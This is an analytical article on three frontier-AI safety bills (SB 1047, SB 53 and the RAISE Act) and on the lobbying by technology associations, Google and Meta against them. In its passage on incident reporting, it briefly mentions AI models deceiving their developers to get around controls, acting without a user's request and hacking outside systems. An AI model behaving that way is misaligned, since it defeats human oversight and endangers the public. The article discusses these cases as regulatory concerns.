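# Technology trade associations, Google and Meta on SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

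## What did the three bills require, and who spoke for the technology industry?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state bills about frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. All three were meant to reduce catastrophic risk, such as the chance that a frontier model helps someone build a biological weapon or carries out a destructive cyberattack without human supervision. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, short for the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act.

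California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, according to the law firm Foley (2024), and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

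Trade associations argued against all three bills. Five appear repeatedly in the debate: TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Google and Meta also took part. Both build large AI models, so they had a direct stake in what the bills would require of developers.

### Two ways to write a safety rule

A law on restaurant kitchens might require the owner to log the refrigerator's temperature twice a day and show the log to an inspector. An owner who skips the log breaks that law even if no customer gets sick. Another law might set no rules for the refrigerator and instead fine the owner when the food makes somebody ill.

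The temperature log is a process mandate, which is a legal duty to take stated steps, such as writing a safety plan, testing, auditing or reporting, whether or not harm occurs. The fine for illness is an outcome rule, which forbids or penalises a specified harm and lets the regulated person decide how to avoid it. The three AI bills rely heavily on process mandates, but none relies on them alone.

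### The bills side by side

Relying on legislative summaries to learn what the bills required is risky because the bills kept changing. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June 2024 hearing, described third-party audits beginning in 2028. The final bill moved them up to 2026. In July 2025, the same committee proposed in its analysis *SB 53* (2025) that the later bill require audits from 2030, but the requirement was gone by September.

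The comparison below uses the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the signed version of its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as it passed in June 2025. "Operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act use the term "safety and security protocol" instead.

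| | SB 1047 (final text, 2024) | SB 53 (signed text, 2025) | RAISE Act (as passed, June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million; also some who heavily retrain such a model | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers that have trained a frontier model (above 10^26 operations and $100 million) and spent over $100 million in total on such training |
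| Harm in view | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable grave harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| Duties before release | Before training: cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a published safety framework. Before release: a risk assessment, test records and safeguards | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a transparency report with each new model | Publish a safety framework, keep test records and put safeguards in place |
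| Duties after release | Yearly review; yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer | Yearly review; regular summaries to the state of risks from the company's internal use of its models | Yearly review |
| Ban on release | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None | None |
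| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then up to 30%, where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then up to $30 million |
| Fate | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026 |

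SB 1047 imposed duties earlier than the other two bills did, starting before a developer began training, when nobody could yet test the model. The developer had to be able to stop the training run, the model, and every copy under its control. It also had to write its safety framework in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. Operators of large computing clusters also had duties, including checking the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

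Much of this depended on the terms "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk", for which the bill set no numerical threshold. It gave courts four factors to consider in judging a developer's care: the quality of the framework, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. The bill described these factors as relevant but not conclusive.

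### The ban on risky releases

Two of the bills restricted the release of models as well as requiring plans and paperwork. SB 1047 prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and New York's RAISE Act had the same kind of ban when the legislature passed it. A reader could miss the New York ban because it appears under the heading "Transparency requirements".

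A ban like this leaves the developer free to choose how to make a model safe, as an outcome rule does, but a developer can break it before anyone is harmed. It therefore fits neither half of the restaurant example and is closer to an inspector's power to keep a kitchen shut because the meat has gone off. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published in October 2025, described the New York version as a bar on release when a company's own tests find an unreasonable risk, and so as a way to make companies follow their own policies. The clause is broader than that because it doesn't mention the company's tests. A developer whose tests found no unreasonable risk could still be in breach if a court found the risk unreasonable.

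### Fines and incident reports

SB 1047 imposed the most duties of the three bills, but it reserved its percentage fines for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped an audit without causing such harm or threat could face a court order but not the 10% fine. So although the bill regulated process, its percentage fines depended mostly on outcomes. Under the RAISE Act, any breach of the main section exposed a developer to a fine of up to $10 million, whether or not it caused or threatened harm.

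For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the smallest that SB 1047 covered, the bill's caps would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as the RAISE Act's. For a $1 billion training run, SB 1047's caps would have risen to $100 million and $300 million, while the RAISE Act's would not have changed. SB 53's cap is far lower. Its fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but they do not face the civil penalty.

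Thresholds based on revenue and training cost also cover different companies. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the researcher Ilya Sutskever, which was thought to be doing large training runs without earning revenue. The RAISE Act as passed could apply in full to such a company, while SB 53 would impose only the lighter set of duties.

The bills also differ in which incidents developers must report. Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, an incident could count because it showed an increased risk of critical harm, such as when a model acted without a user's request. SB 53 mostly counts incidents that have already hurt someone. If a model breaks into an outside company's computers and nobody is injured, then short of a catastrophe, SB 53 requires a report only if the model also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raised catastrophic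 risk. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called the gap a mistake.

### Why "transparency-only" is a loose fit for SB 53

SB 53 has a reputation as a disclosure law, which official descriptions reinforce. Assembly committee staff called the bill "very light-touch" in their September 2025 analysis and wrote that it "simply requires developers to explain" whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) also describes the framework as something a company must publish.

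A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. This is a process mandate as well as a publication requirement, though the company chooses the process. The penalty clause covers failure to follow the framework as well as failure to publish documents. If a company promised in its framework that outside experts would test each new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons, then released a model without that test, California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million, even if no one was hurt and the company had published everything on time.

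How much this binds a company depends on what the company promises. The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client to promise little. A company can also lawfully drop a safety commitment, provided that it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

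In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the design as trusting companies to devise their own risk practices and giving public bodies the means to check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also treats the law as holding developers to safety commitments. The checking looks like the weaker part of the design, because without an audit the attorney general would probably learn of a broken promise from the company's own documents, an incident report or a whistleblower, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation.

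### The five associations

TechNet is a national trade association of technology companies and investors. It has an office in Sacramento and, according to TechNet's *Our Story*, lobbies in all 50 states. TechNet lists Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs and chief legal officer, on its executive council. Google's head of government affairs reports to him.

CalChamber is a California business lobby that represents employers across the state's economy. Most of them will never train an AI model, so its letters are weak evidence of Google's or Meta's particular interests.

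Chamber of Progress describes itself in the National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* as a center-left policy coalition for the technology industry. Adam Kovacevich, a former head of policy at Google, founded it in 2021. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) named Google and Facebook (now Meta) among the coalition's first funders.

NetChoice represents online businesses and has often gone to court to block state internet laws. Its members have included both Google and Meta.

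The Silicon Valley Leadership Group represents employers in the region where much of the AI industry is based. Google included it in a 2025 list of the politically active organisations that receive its most substantial contributions. The list also includes the libertarian Cato Institute and the liberal Center for American Progress, so Google clearly does not agree with every group it funds.

### What a coalition letter can tell us

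Associations put their views to lawmakers in letters. For a coalition letter, one association usually drafts and circulates the text, and others add their names. The letter goes to the bill's author, to a committee or, once the bill has passed, to the governor. In California, committee staff record each organisation's position in the analysis that legislators read before they vote.

A group listed as "oppose" wants the bill to fail, while one listed as "oppose unless amended" will drop its opposition if the bill's author makes the changes it names. CalChamber and a coalition of technology associations were opposed unless amended on SB 53 in July 2025, while Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. These listings can go out of date within days. When the committee took up SB 53 again that September, its staff warned that some groups might not have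 had time to respond to amendments from the week before.

A trade association's letter states the association's position, and its members may disagree. For example, TechNet has announced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a member. Anthropic supported SB 53 in its own name, while TechNet's formal position was to oppose the bill unless amended.

Companies that fund Chamber of Progress cannot vote on or veto its positions, and the group says it does not speak for individual partners. Kovacevich told Axios that this set it apart from other Washington groups. In groups whose members do vote, the majority can outvote a dissenter, or the group can raise only the objections that all members share.

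A letter from TechNet or Chamber of Progress is therefore weak evidence of what Google or Meta thinks, and a statement in the company's own name is much better evidence. Silence is harder to interpret, because a company that signs nothing while its association fights a bill may disagree with the letter or may be content to let the association send it.

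## What did the associations, Google and Meta object to in SB 1047?

Google and Meta both wrote to California lawmakers against SB 1047 in their own names. Google predicted that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In June 2024 Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter criticising the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for placing "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman added that industry and governments were still working out which safety tests to use, which suggests that Meta wanted the state to wait. Neither outlet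 quoted a specific amendment that either company wanted.

The associations went into more detail. CalChamber wrote its first coalition letter on March 26, 2024, for itself, TechNet and six other groups, including the computer-industry association CCIA (2024). Chamber of Progress had sent its own letter two weeks earlier.

### Did a developer have to certify a model before training it?

CalChamber claimed in March that SB 1047 would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. The claim concerned the "positive safety determination", a developer's certified finding that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had or came close to having a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability meant the ability to help cause the catastrophic harm the bill was meant to prevent.

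CalChamber argued that a company has to train a model before testing it, and test it before certifying it. If certification had to come before training, no company could begin, which CalChamber called a "perpetual catch-22". Chamber of Progress (2024) also considered certification "effectively impossible" and wrote that halting development seemed to be the bill's "transparent aim".

The argument fails because the bill didn't require certification before training. The March text required a developer to "determine whether it can make" the finding. A developer that answered no could still train the model if it first secured its systems, built a way to shut the model down and wrote a safety framework. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) pointed this out in its analysis for an April 2 hearing. Its staff expected most developers to be unable to certify their models before training.

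A company planning a model far larger than any before it couldn't know what the model would be able to do, so it couldn't certify the model before training. It would put the safeguards in place, train the model, then test it and try again to certify it. If it still couldn't, it could release the model with further safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The March text also prohibited a developer from starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. CalChamber could have made the narrower complaint that this required a company to judge the risk before the model existed, which is difficult but not a catch-22.

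The day after the hearing, CalChamber (2024) still told its readers that developers would have to make a positive safety determination before training. The marked-up text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows that Wiener's amendments later in April replaced the determination with an optional "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may". CalChamber wrote again in May, this time for ten groups, including the software association SIIA (2024) and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and called the change "a distinction without a difference".

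The coalition was mostly right about that, because the test for the exemption was almost word for word the old one. But to make the point, it explained that a developer without an exemption faced the same safeguards as a developer that couldn't certify its model under the earlier text. The catch-22 argument had omitted that a developer could train a model by following those safeguards, and the argument no longer appeared in the May letter. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption, and the final bill had none.

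### "Reasonable margin for safety" and "reasonable care"

CalChamber had a better case that the bill was vague. A developer certifying a model had to allow "a reasonable margin for safety", but the bill didn't specify how wide. A model could count as hazardous even if the dangerous ability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data). The bill also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well on "commonly used" benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

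The Judiciary Committee's staff agreed with part of this criticism. They wrote that the definition of a covered model was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. They called the duty to follow outside safety guidance "arguably overly vague" and noted that many of the bill's standards depended on the word "reasonable". Wiener replied that he had left the guidance open-ended on purpose because the field was still changing, but he promised to keep working on the wording.

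The final text dropped the safety margin, the term "hazardous capability" and the performance test. It now mainly required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In a September 6 letter urging Newsom to veto the bill, CalChamber (2024) also objected to this standard, asking whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate the possibility" that a third party would misuse it.

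The text of SB 1047 prohibits only unreasonable risks, so it allows reasonable ones. Reasonable care is also an old standard. Californians are already responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi called reasonable care the default in common law and stressed that it does not require anyone to prevent all harm.

An old standard can be hard to apply to a new product. Courts have spent a century deciding what a careful driver does, but they have had no practice deciding how a careful developer tests whether a model can help make a pathogen. Meta made this point when it told Wiener that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the testing he had in mind. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered the same complaint from Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren by citing detailed draft guidance that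 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had published in July, a month after Meta wrote. He argued that waiting for complete standards would mean never passing a law. The draft gave developers and courts something to work from, but a company trying to comply in 2025 would still have had to guess at some of what a court would expect.

The text of the final bill doesn't support other complaints about vagueness. CalChamber told Newsom that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns. A phishing campaign would have counted only if it led to mass casualties, $500 million in damage or comparably grave harm. NetChoice (2024), Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and five other groups complained in a joint letter that August that nobody could know the "average market price" of computing power, which decided which models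 the bill covered, because cloud customers negotiate private discounts. But the bill accepted the developer's own reasonable estimate. The signatories also feared that a state agency would redefine "covered model" at will. The agency could change the threshold for computing power, but only the legislature could remove the $100 million floor.

### Liability for what other people do

In March CalChamber warned that developers might be liable "for downstream uses over which they have no control", and argued that responsibility should rest with the user who intended the harm. By September it was telling Newsom that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability". It compared the bill to a law requiring the designer of any engine above a certain horsepower to guarantee that nobody could ever use it to build a dangerous car. The designer would be "automatically liable" for such a car even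 if the engine had no defect.

CalChamber described strict liability, which is liability without fault. SB 1047 instead required reasonable care, and the California Legislature excluded three kinds of harm from the final definition of critical harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The second was harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially add to the software's ability to cause it. The third was harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. A similar law on engines would have required the designer to consider catastrophic misuse before selling the engine and to take sensible precautions, but not to provide a guarantee against harm.

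CalChamber's own example was a third party who fine-tunes a model on data about chemical or biological weapons. SB 1047 did expect the original developer to plan for that, because its safety framework had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications. For large modifications, the bill put duties on the person who made them. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. For smaller modifications the original developer could keep some responsibility for a version it had no part in making. (Read literally, the definition left out copies that someone had fine-tuned for $10 million or less, which looks like a drafting slip.)

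The phrase "regardless of culpability" is therefore wrong about the duty of care. It is more accurate for the ban on release, because a developer that tested diligently could still break the ban by misjudging the risk. Even then, the percentage fines required harm or an imminent threat.

Meta's main worry was open models, such as its own Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. It argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they feared being held responsible for everything strangers did with them. The associations added that no developer can switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. The early text gave them reason to worry, because it defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies on any computer in the possession "of a person", without saying which person. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models the developer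 controlled. The Assembly committee's staff had already assured open-source users that their downloads "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

That amendment dealt with the shutdown problem, but open models differ in other ways. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't add a filter or block a user when something goes wrong, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers, and users can strip out the safeguards. A model that poses a reasonable risk behind a company's controls might therefore pose an unreasonable one as a free download. Open release stayed legal whenever the risk was reasonable, so CalChamber exaggerated when it said that the bill would foreclose open release of large models. But SB 1047 could well have led Meta to keep a very capable model closed.

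### Compliance costs, customer checks and incumbents

CalChamber warned of "high compliance costs", and the joint letter in August called them "burdensome". None of the associations' letters estimates developers' compliance costs, but CalChamber twice put the cost to the state at "tens of millions of dollars" without showing a calculation. In May it linked that figure to both new public bodies and lost tax revenue, and in September it gave the same figure for lost tax revenue alone.

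The Assembly committee's staff called the duties "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments. For the cheapest model the bill covered, a hypothetical $2 million compliance programme would have added about 2% to the $100 million cost of computing power. The real cost of compliance could have been much higher, especially with yearly audits, and the associations' members were in the best position to provide a figure.

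CalChamber objected in more detail to the rules for computing clusters, the large groups of linked machines on which companies train models. It wrote that operators would have to collect identifying information from customers, guess their intentions and build their own emergency shutdown, and that this would invade customers' privacy and drive them to cloud providers outside the United States. In earlier letters, it also asked who "operates" a cluster when one company owns the machines and another owns the software that runs them, which is a fair question about the bill's drafting.

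The Judiciary Committee's staff replied that only customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model would face the checks. CalChamber's later letters also misquoted the rule. In its August *Floor Alert*, which urged Assembly members to vote no, and again in September, CalChamber objected that operators must predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The final bill used the word "train" instead. Intent to train is easier to judge because a training run of that size requires buying an enormous amount of computing power.

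Chamber of Progress argued in March that the bill favoured incumbents, because it regulated new models but gave "special treatment" to "derivative models", those built on an existing one. The early text did exempt derivative models from the main duties, but startups also build on other companies' models, so the exemption helped them too. A newcomer could also certify its model by showing that it was less capable than one another developer had already certified. According to Wiener, the largest models at the time had used only about a tenth of the computing power that would bring them under the bill. Google and Meta, two of the largest incumbents, opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it protected them.

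Several opponents predicted that developers would leave California. Wiener answered that leaving would not exempt them from the bill's duties, which applied to any company doing business in the state.

### Should the law punish misuse or regulate development?

The underlying objection was that the bill regulated AI developers and their technology rather than misuse. Chamber of Progress wrote in March that the bill regulated developers "instead of addressing problematic users, or even problematic applications". The joint letter in August said the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", and CalChamber said it regulated "the technology itself".

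This objection has some merit. A general-purpose model can write a school essay or a threatening letter, and we usually blame the person who sends the letter. Punishing users also leaves developers free to experiment. But punishment comes after the harm, and it does little to deter someone who is willing to die in an attack or lives beyond the reach of American courts. SB 1047 also covered catastrophes that a model itself caused with limited human oversight, and these may involve no criminal user to punish.

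The associations also objected to making developers pay for catastrophes and wanted users to be liable instead, so the principle isn't a preference for outcome rules over process mandates.

The associations were willing to leave developers alone partly because they doubted the danger. Chamber of Progress called the bill's scenarios "speculative fiction", and the joint letter called the harms "entirely theoretical". Nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties, but Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with biological and chemical weapons as a potential threat from their models. Google and Meta also seem to have taken such risks seriously in 2023, when, as the Judiciary Committee's staff noted, they were among seven companies that promised the White House to test their systems for biological and cybersecurity risks before release.

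### What the amendments changed

Wiener and the legislature's committees met several of the objections between April and August 2024.

| Objection | Early text (March and April 2024) | Final text (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Certification comes before training | Developer considers whether it can certify the model; if not, safeguards apply | No such certification; safeguards apply to every covered model |
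| Criminal liability for a mistaken certificate | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, without the perjury clause |
| Nobody knows which models count | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million; also some costly fine-tuning |
| Developers can't shut down open models | Shutdown reaches all copies, with unclear limits | Shutdown reaches only models that the developer controls |
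| The standard is impossible to meet | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, with a margin for safety | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk |
| A new regulator has too much power | Frontier Model Division | No division; a board approves updates to the thresholds |
| Customer checks are intrusive | Required | Still required |

Opponents had drawn some of their strongest talking points from the perjury clause. Chamber of Progress' campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, warned of up to four years in prison and quoted a critic who compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. CalChamber acknowledged in August that amendments had "touched on" perjury and the timing of training, but said they left most of the core concerns in place.

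Anthropic, which would have had to comply with the bill and had asked for changes of its own, judged the same amendments differently. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain.

The associations still wanted a veto because they objected to the bill in principle, and redrafting could not change that. The joint letter's signatories accepted that the bill's supporters had amended it "in good faith", but said that no amendment could fix a bill that regulated development. CalChamber told Newsom that "you cannot fine-tune or clarify" something broken at its core. It also spent pages of its letters on unclear definitions, and some of those complaints were justified, but by its own account better definitions would not have changed its position. It said it might support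 a different bill the following year, perhaps one based on federal safety standards.

### Which arguments did Newsom accept?

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) adopted two of the associations' arguments. One, which CalChamber had been making since March, was that a threshold based on computing power would miss small but dangerous models. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and he feared that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. The argument about small models was an odd one for the associations to make, since it leads naturally to a law that covers more models.

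Newsom also agreed that the bill paid too little attention to how people use AI. He objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. CalChamber had similarly complained that the bill regulated technology instead of its "high-risk applications". But one model can perform both basic and dangerous functions, so a developer can't test the basic ones separately.

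He rejected the claims that the danger was imaginary and that only Washington should act. "To those who say there's no problem here to solve", he wrote, "I disagree." He said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails", contrary to the view that the law should deal only with misuse.

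Newsom did not mention the catch-22, downstream liability, open models or customer checks, the subjects that fill most of CalChamber's letters. He criticized thresholds based on computing power, but a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses one.

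## Did their opposition soften when SB 53 asked mainly for disclosure?

In its September 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, CalChamber wrote that many of its members had backed the AI executive orders from Newsom and the White House, as well as the voluntary safety commitments that companies had made to the White House. It offered to support "doing something similar in California" the next year, by executive order or bill, perhaps building on new federal safety standards. TechNet, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) also signed the letter, but Chamber of Progress and NetChoice did not.

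SB 53 is a reasonable test of that offer. It requires safety plans like those several large developers had already promised voluntarily, and it leaves out SB 1047's customer checks, shutdown requirement and ban on risky releases. The plans must also explain how the developer uses national and international standards, which is close to what CalChamber had suggested. But the offer was loosely worded, and CalChamber could fairly say that a law with fines is not very similar to a voluntary promise.

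CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA became more willing to negotiate but never supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright, even though it had signed the offer.

### What the coalition asked for and what it got

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on regulation. The panel published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow the report more closely, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

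The new text appeared on July 8. CalChamber's coalition responded on July 12 with what it called its initial views, and wrote again in September after further amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduced the first letter in its analysis for a July 16 hearing and the second in its September analysis.

| What the coalition asked for in July | What the September 5 text provided | What it still wanted in September |
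|---|---|---|
| Coverage by model risk instead of developer size | A definition of "frontier model" based on computing power; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Coverage by risk, including small developers |
| No power for the attorney general to redefine who is covered | Only the legislature can change the definition; a state department advises it | Nothing more |
| Clearer, narrower definitions of the dangers | One definition in place of two; exemptions for public information and lawful federal activity | Nothing more, except in the whistleblower rules |
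| Relief for models modified by others | No specific rule on modified models | A statement that the original developer's duties don't extend to substantially modified models |
| Less detailed disclosure, with existing model cards accepted | Less detail; model cards accepted | Nothing more on model cards |
| Broader protection for trade secrets and other confidential information | Confidential summaries to the state about internal use, instead of publication; same grounds for redaction | No duty to justify redactions; less frequent summaries |
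| Safeguards against abuse of the whistleblower rules; contractors covered, but not defined as employees | Contractors not covered; only employees responsible for the relevant risks | No special whistleblower law for AI |
| Penalties for false statements only if intentional | An exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith | Nothing more |
| Flexibility in the 15-day deadline for incident reports | Same deadline; developers may amend a report later | More flexibility |
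| A 60-day right to cure, and enforcement only for material failures | No right to cure; fines of up to $1 million | The same |

The coalition got all or much of what it wanted on about half of these points. It also benefited from two changes it had not requested in its July letter. Wiener dropped the independent audits that the committee had added later that month, and the final bill stopped cities and counties from making their own frontier-model rules. The committee's staff wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns".

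In September the coalition thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and listed further changes it wanted. A year earlier, CalChamber had told Newsom that no amendment could repair SB 1047. By this measure its opposition had softened from rejecting the whole approach to arguing about how to write the rules.

### The fine for a paperwork error

A later amendment made the bill worse for companies worried about small mistakes. The committee's July amendments had set three tiers of penalties. The lowest covered unknowing violations, such as publishing a report late, that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The fine was at most $10,000, and a company could avoid it for a first violation by correcting the problem within 30 days. The highest tier, for knowing violations that created such a risk, carried fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $10 million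 for later ones.

By September a single cap of $1 million had replaced the tiers. This cut the maximum fine by 90%, but it also removed the low cap on minor violations and the 30-day cure period, which the coalition had asked in July to lengthen.

It complained that the bill "imposes a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". That overstates the penalty, because $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. A court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a report published two days late. But the September text, unlike the July amendments, did not guarantee a small fine for a small error. Restoring the lowest tier of fines would have met much of the complaint without weakening the penalties for dangerous conduct.

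### Incident reports, secrets and modified models

The coalition objected in both letters that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. But the September text required the first report to include only the date, a short description, why the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use. A company could send a corrected version when it learned more.

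The complaints about having to reveal secrets also went further than the bill's text supported. In July the coalition compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting a map of its security cameras online. But the bill already let companies redact details that would endanger their cybersecurity, provided they explained in general terms what they had removed.

In September the coalition objected to the summaries of internal risks that large developers would send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It called a report every three months "unnecessary" and warned that hackers might steal the information. The bill let a company set another reasonable schedule and exempted the summaries from public-records requests. Theft was still a legitimate concern, because a state office holding several companies' risk assessments would be an attractive target.

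The coalition was more persuasive about modified models. SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models. Meta might publish a model's weights, and a stranger might retrain a copy that then injures someone. The September text did not settle whether that copy was still Meta's model. The reporting deadline runs from discovery, so Meta could not miss it for an incident it had never heard of. But Meta might read about an incident in the news and have no access to the computers involved. A sentence on who must report would have helped, though lawmakers would also have had to define how much modification is "substantial".

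This problem was smaller than the one the coalition had raised in 2024. SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to publish, report or follow its own plan, but not for the harm a model causes. In July, the coalition wrote that it "greatly" appreciated the new focus compared with SB 1047.

### The whistleblower request grew

In July the coalition asked for protection against abuse of the whistleblower rules. It also objected to defining contractors as employees, though it suggested covering both groups under a different term. Lawmakers went further, excluding contractors and limiting the rules to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that these late changes weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought.

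The coalition then objected to any special rules. It argued in September that existing law already covered AI workers, and that tying protection to illegal conduct gave everyone a clear line. But an employee may see something dangerous that isn't illegal, such as a company releasing a model without running the tests in its own safety policy. The Working Group had used a very similar example to explain why lawmakers might want broader protections.

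The coalition also contradicted itself. It said the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, already protected employees who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". A few sentences later, it called SB 53's nearly identical phrase, "specific and substantial danger", inherently subjective.

### How both sides used the Working Group report

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the Working Group. Supporters and opponents of SB 53 could each find plenty to quote in its report.

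The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that SB 53 carried out the report's main ideas: public safety plans, published test results, incident reporting and stronger whistleblower protection. The group acknowledged that the report endorsed no particular bill. CalChamber's coalition argued that SB 53 had strayed from the report.

The coalition was right about company size. The Working Group called thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable" because a small company can build a powerful model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The committee still added a $100 million revenue threshold in July, and presented it as a response to the report's doubts about relying on computing power alone. Wiener later raised the threshold to $500 million.

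However, the coalition quoted selectively. It cited the Working Group's view that computing power works best as a first filter, but left out the next sentence, which said that computing power might still be the most attractive cost-based measure. It also quoted a warning about disclosing "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities" to argue against the confidential summaries. That passage was about warning people who could fix a flaw before disclosing it more broadly, which is a different problem from giving a state office a confidential summary.

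The coalition also did not mention that the Working Group's report had called outside risk assessment "essential". The committee relied on that part of the report when it proposed yearly audits from 2030, which would have given auditors more than four years to build capacity. Removing the audits took SB 53 further from the report, but the coalition did not complain about that change.

### Should the bill have covered small developers?

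The coalition wanted SB 53 to cover small companies with dangerous models, but in July it also warned against "stifling innovation in lower-resourced environments". These positions are compatible if a developer's duties depend on what its model can do rather than on the company's size. A ten-person company would then have duties if its model could help design a pathogen.

But someone has to test a model to find out what it can do. A law based purely on capability would require at least some testing by every developer, including small ones, unless it first screened models by something easier to measure, such as computing power. The coalition proposed no particular test or threshold, but suggested that the bill might anticipate future national or international benchmarks.

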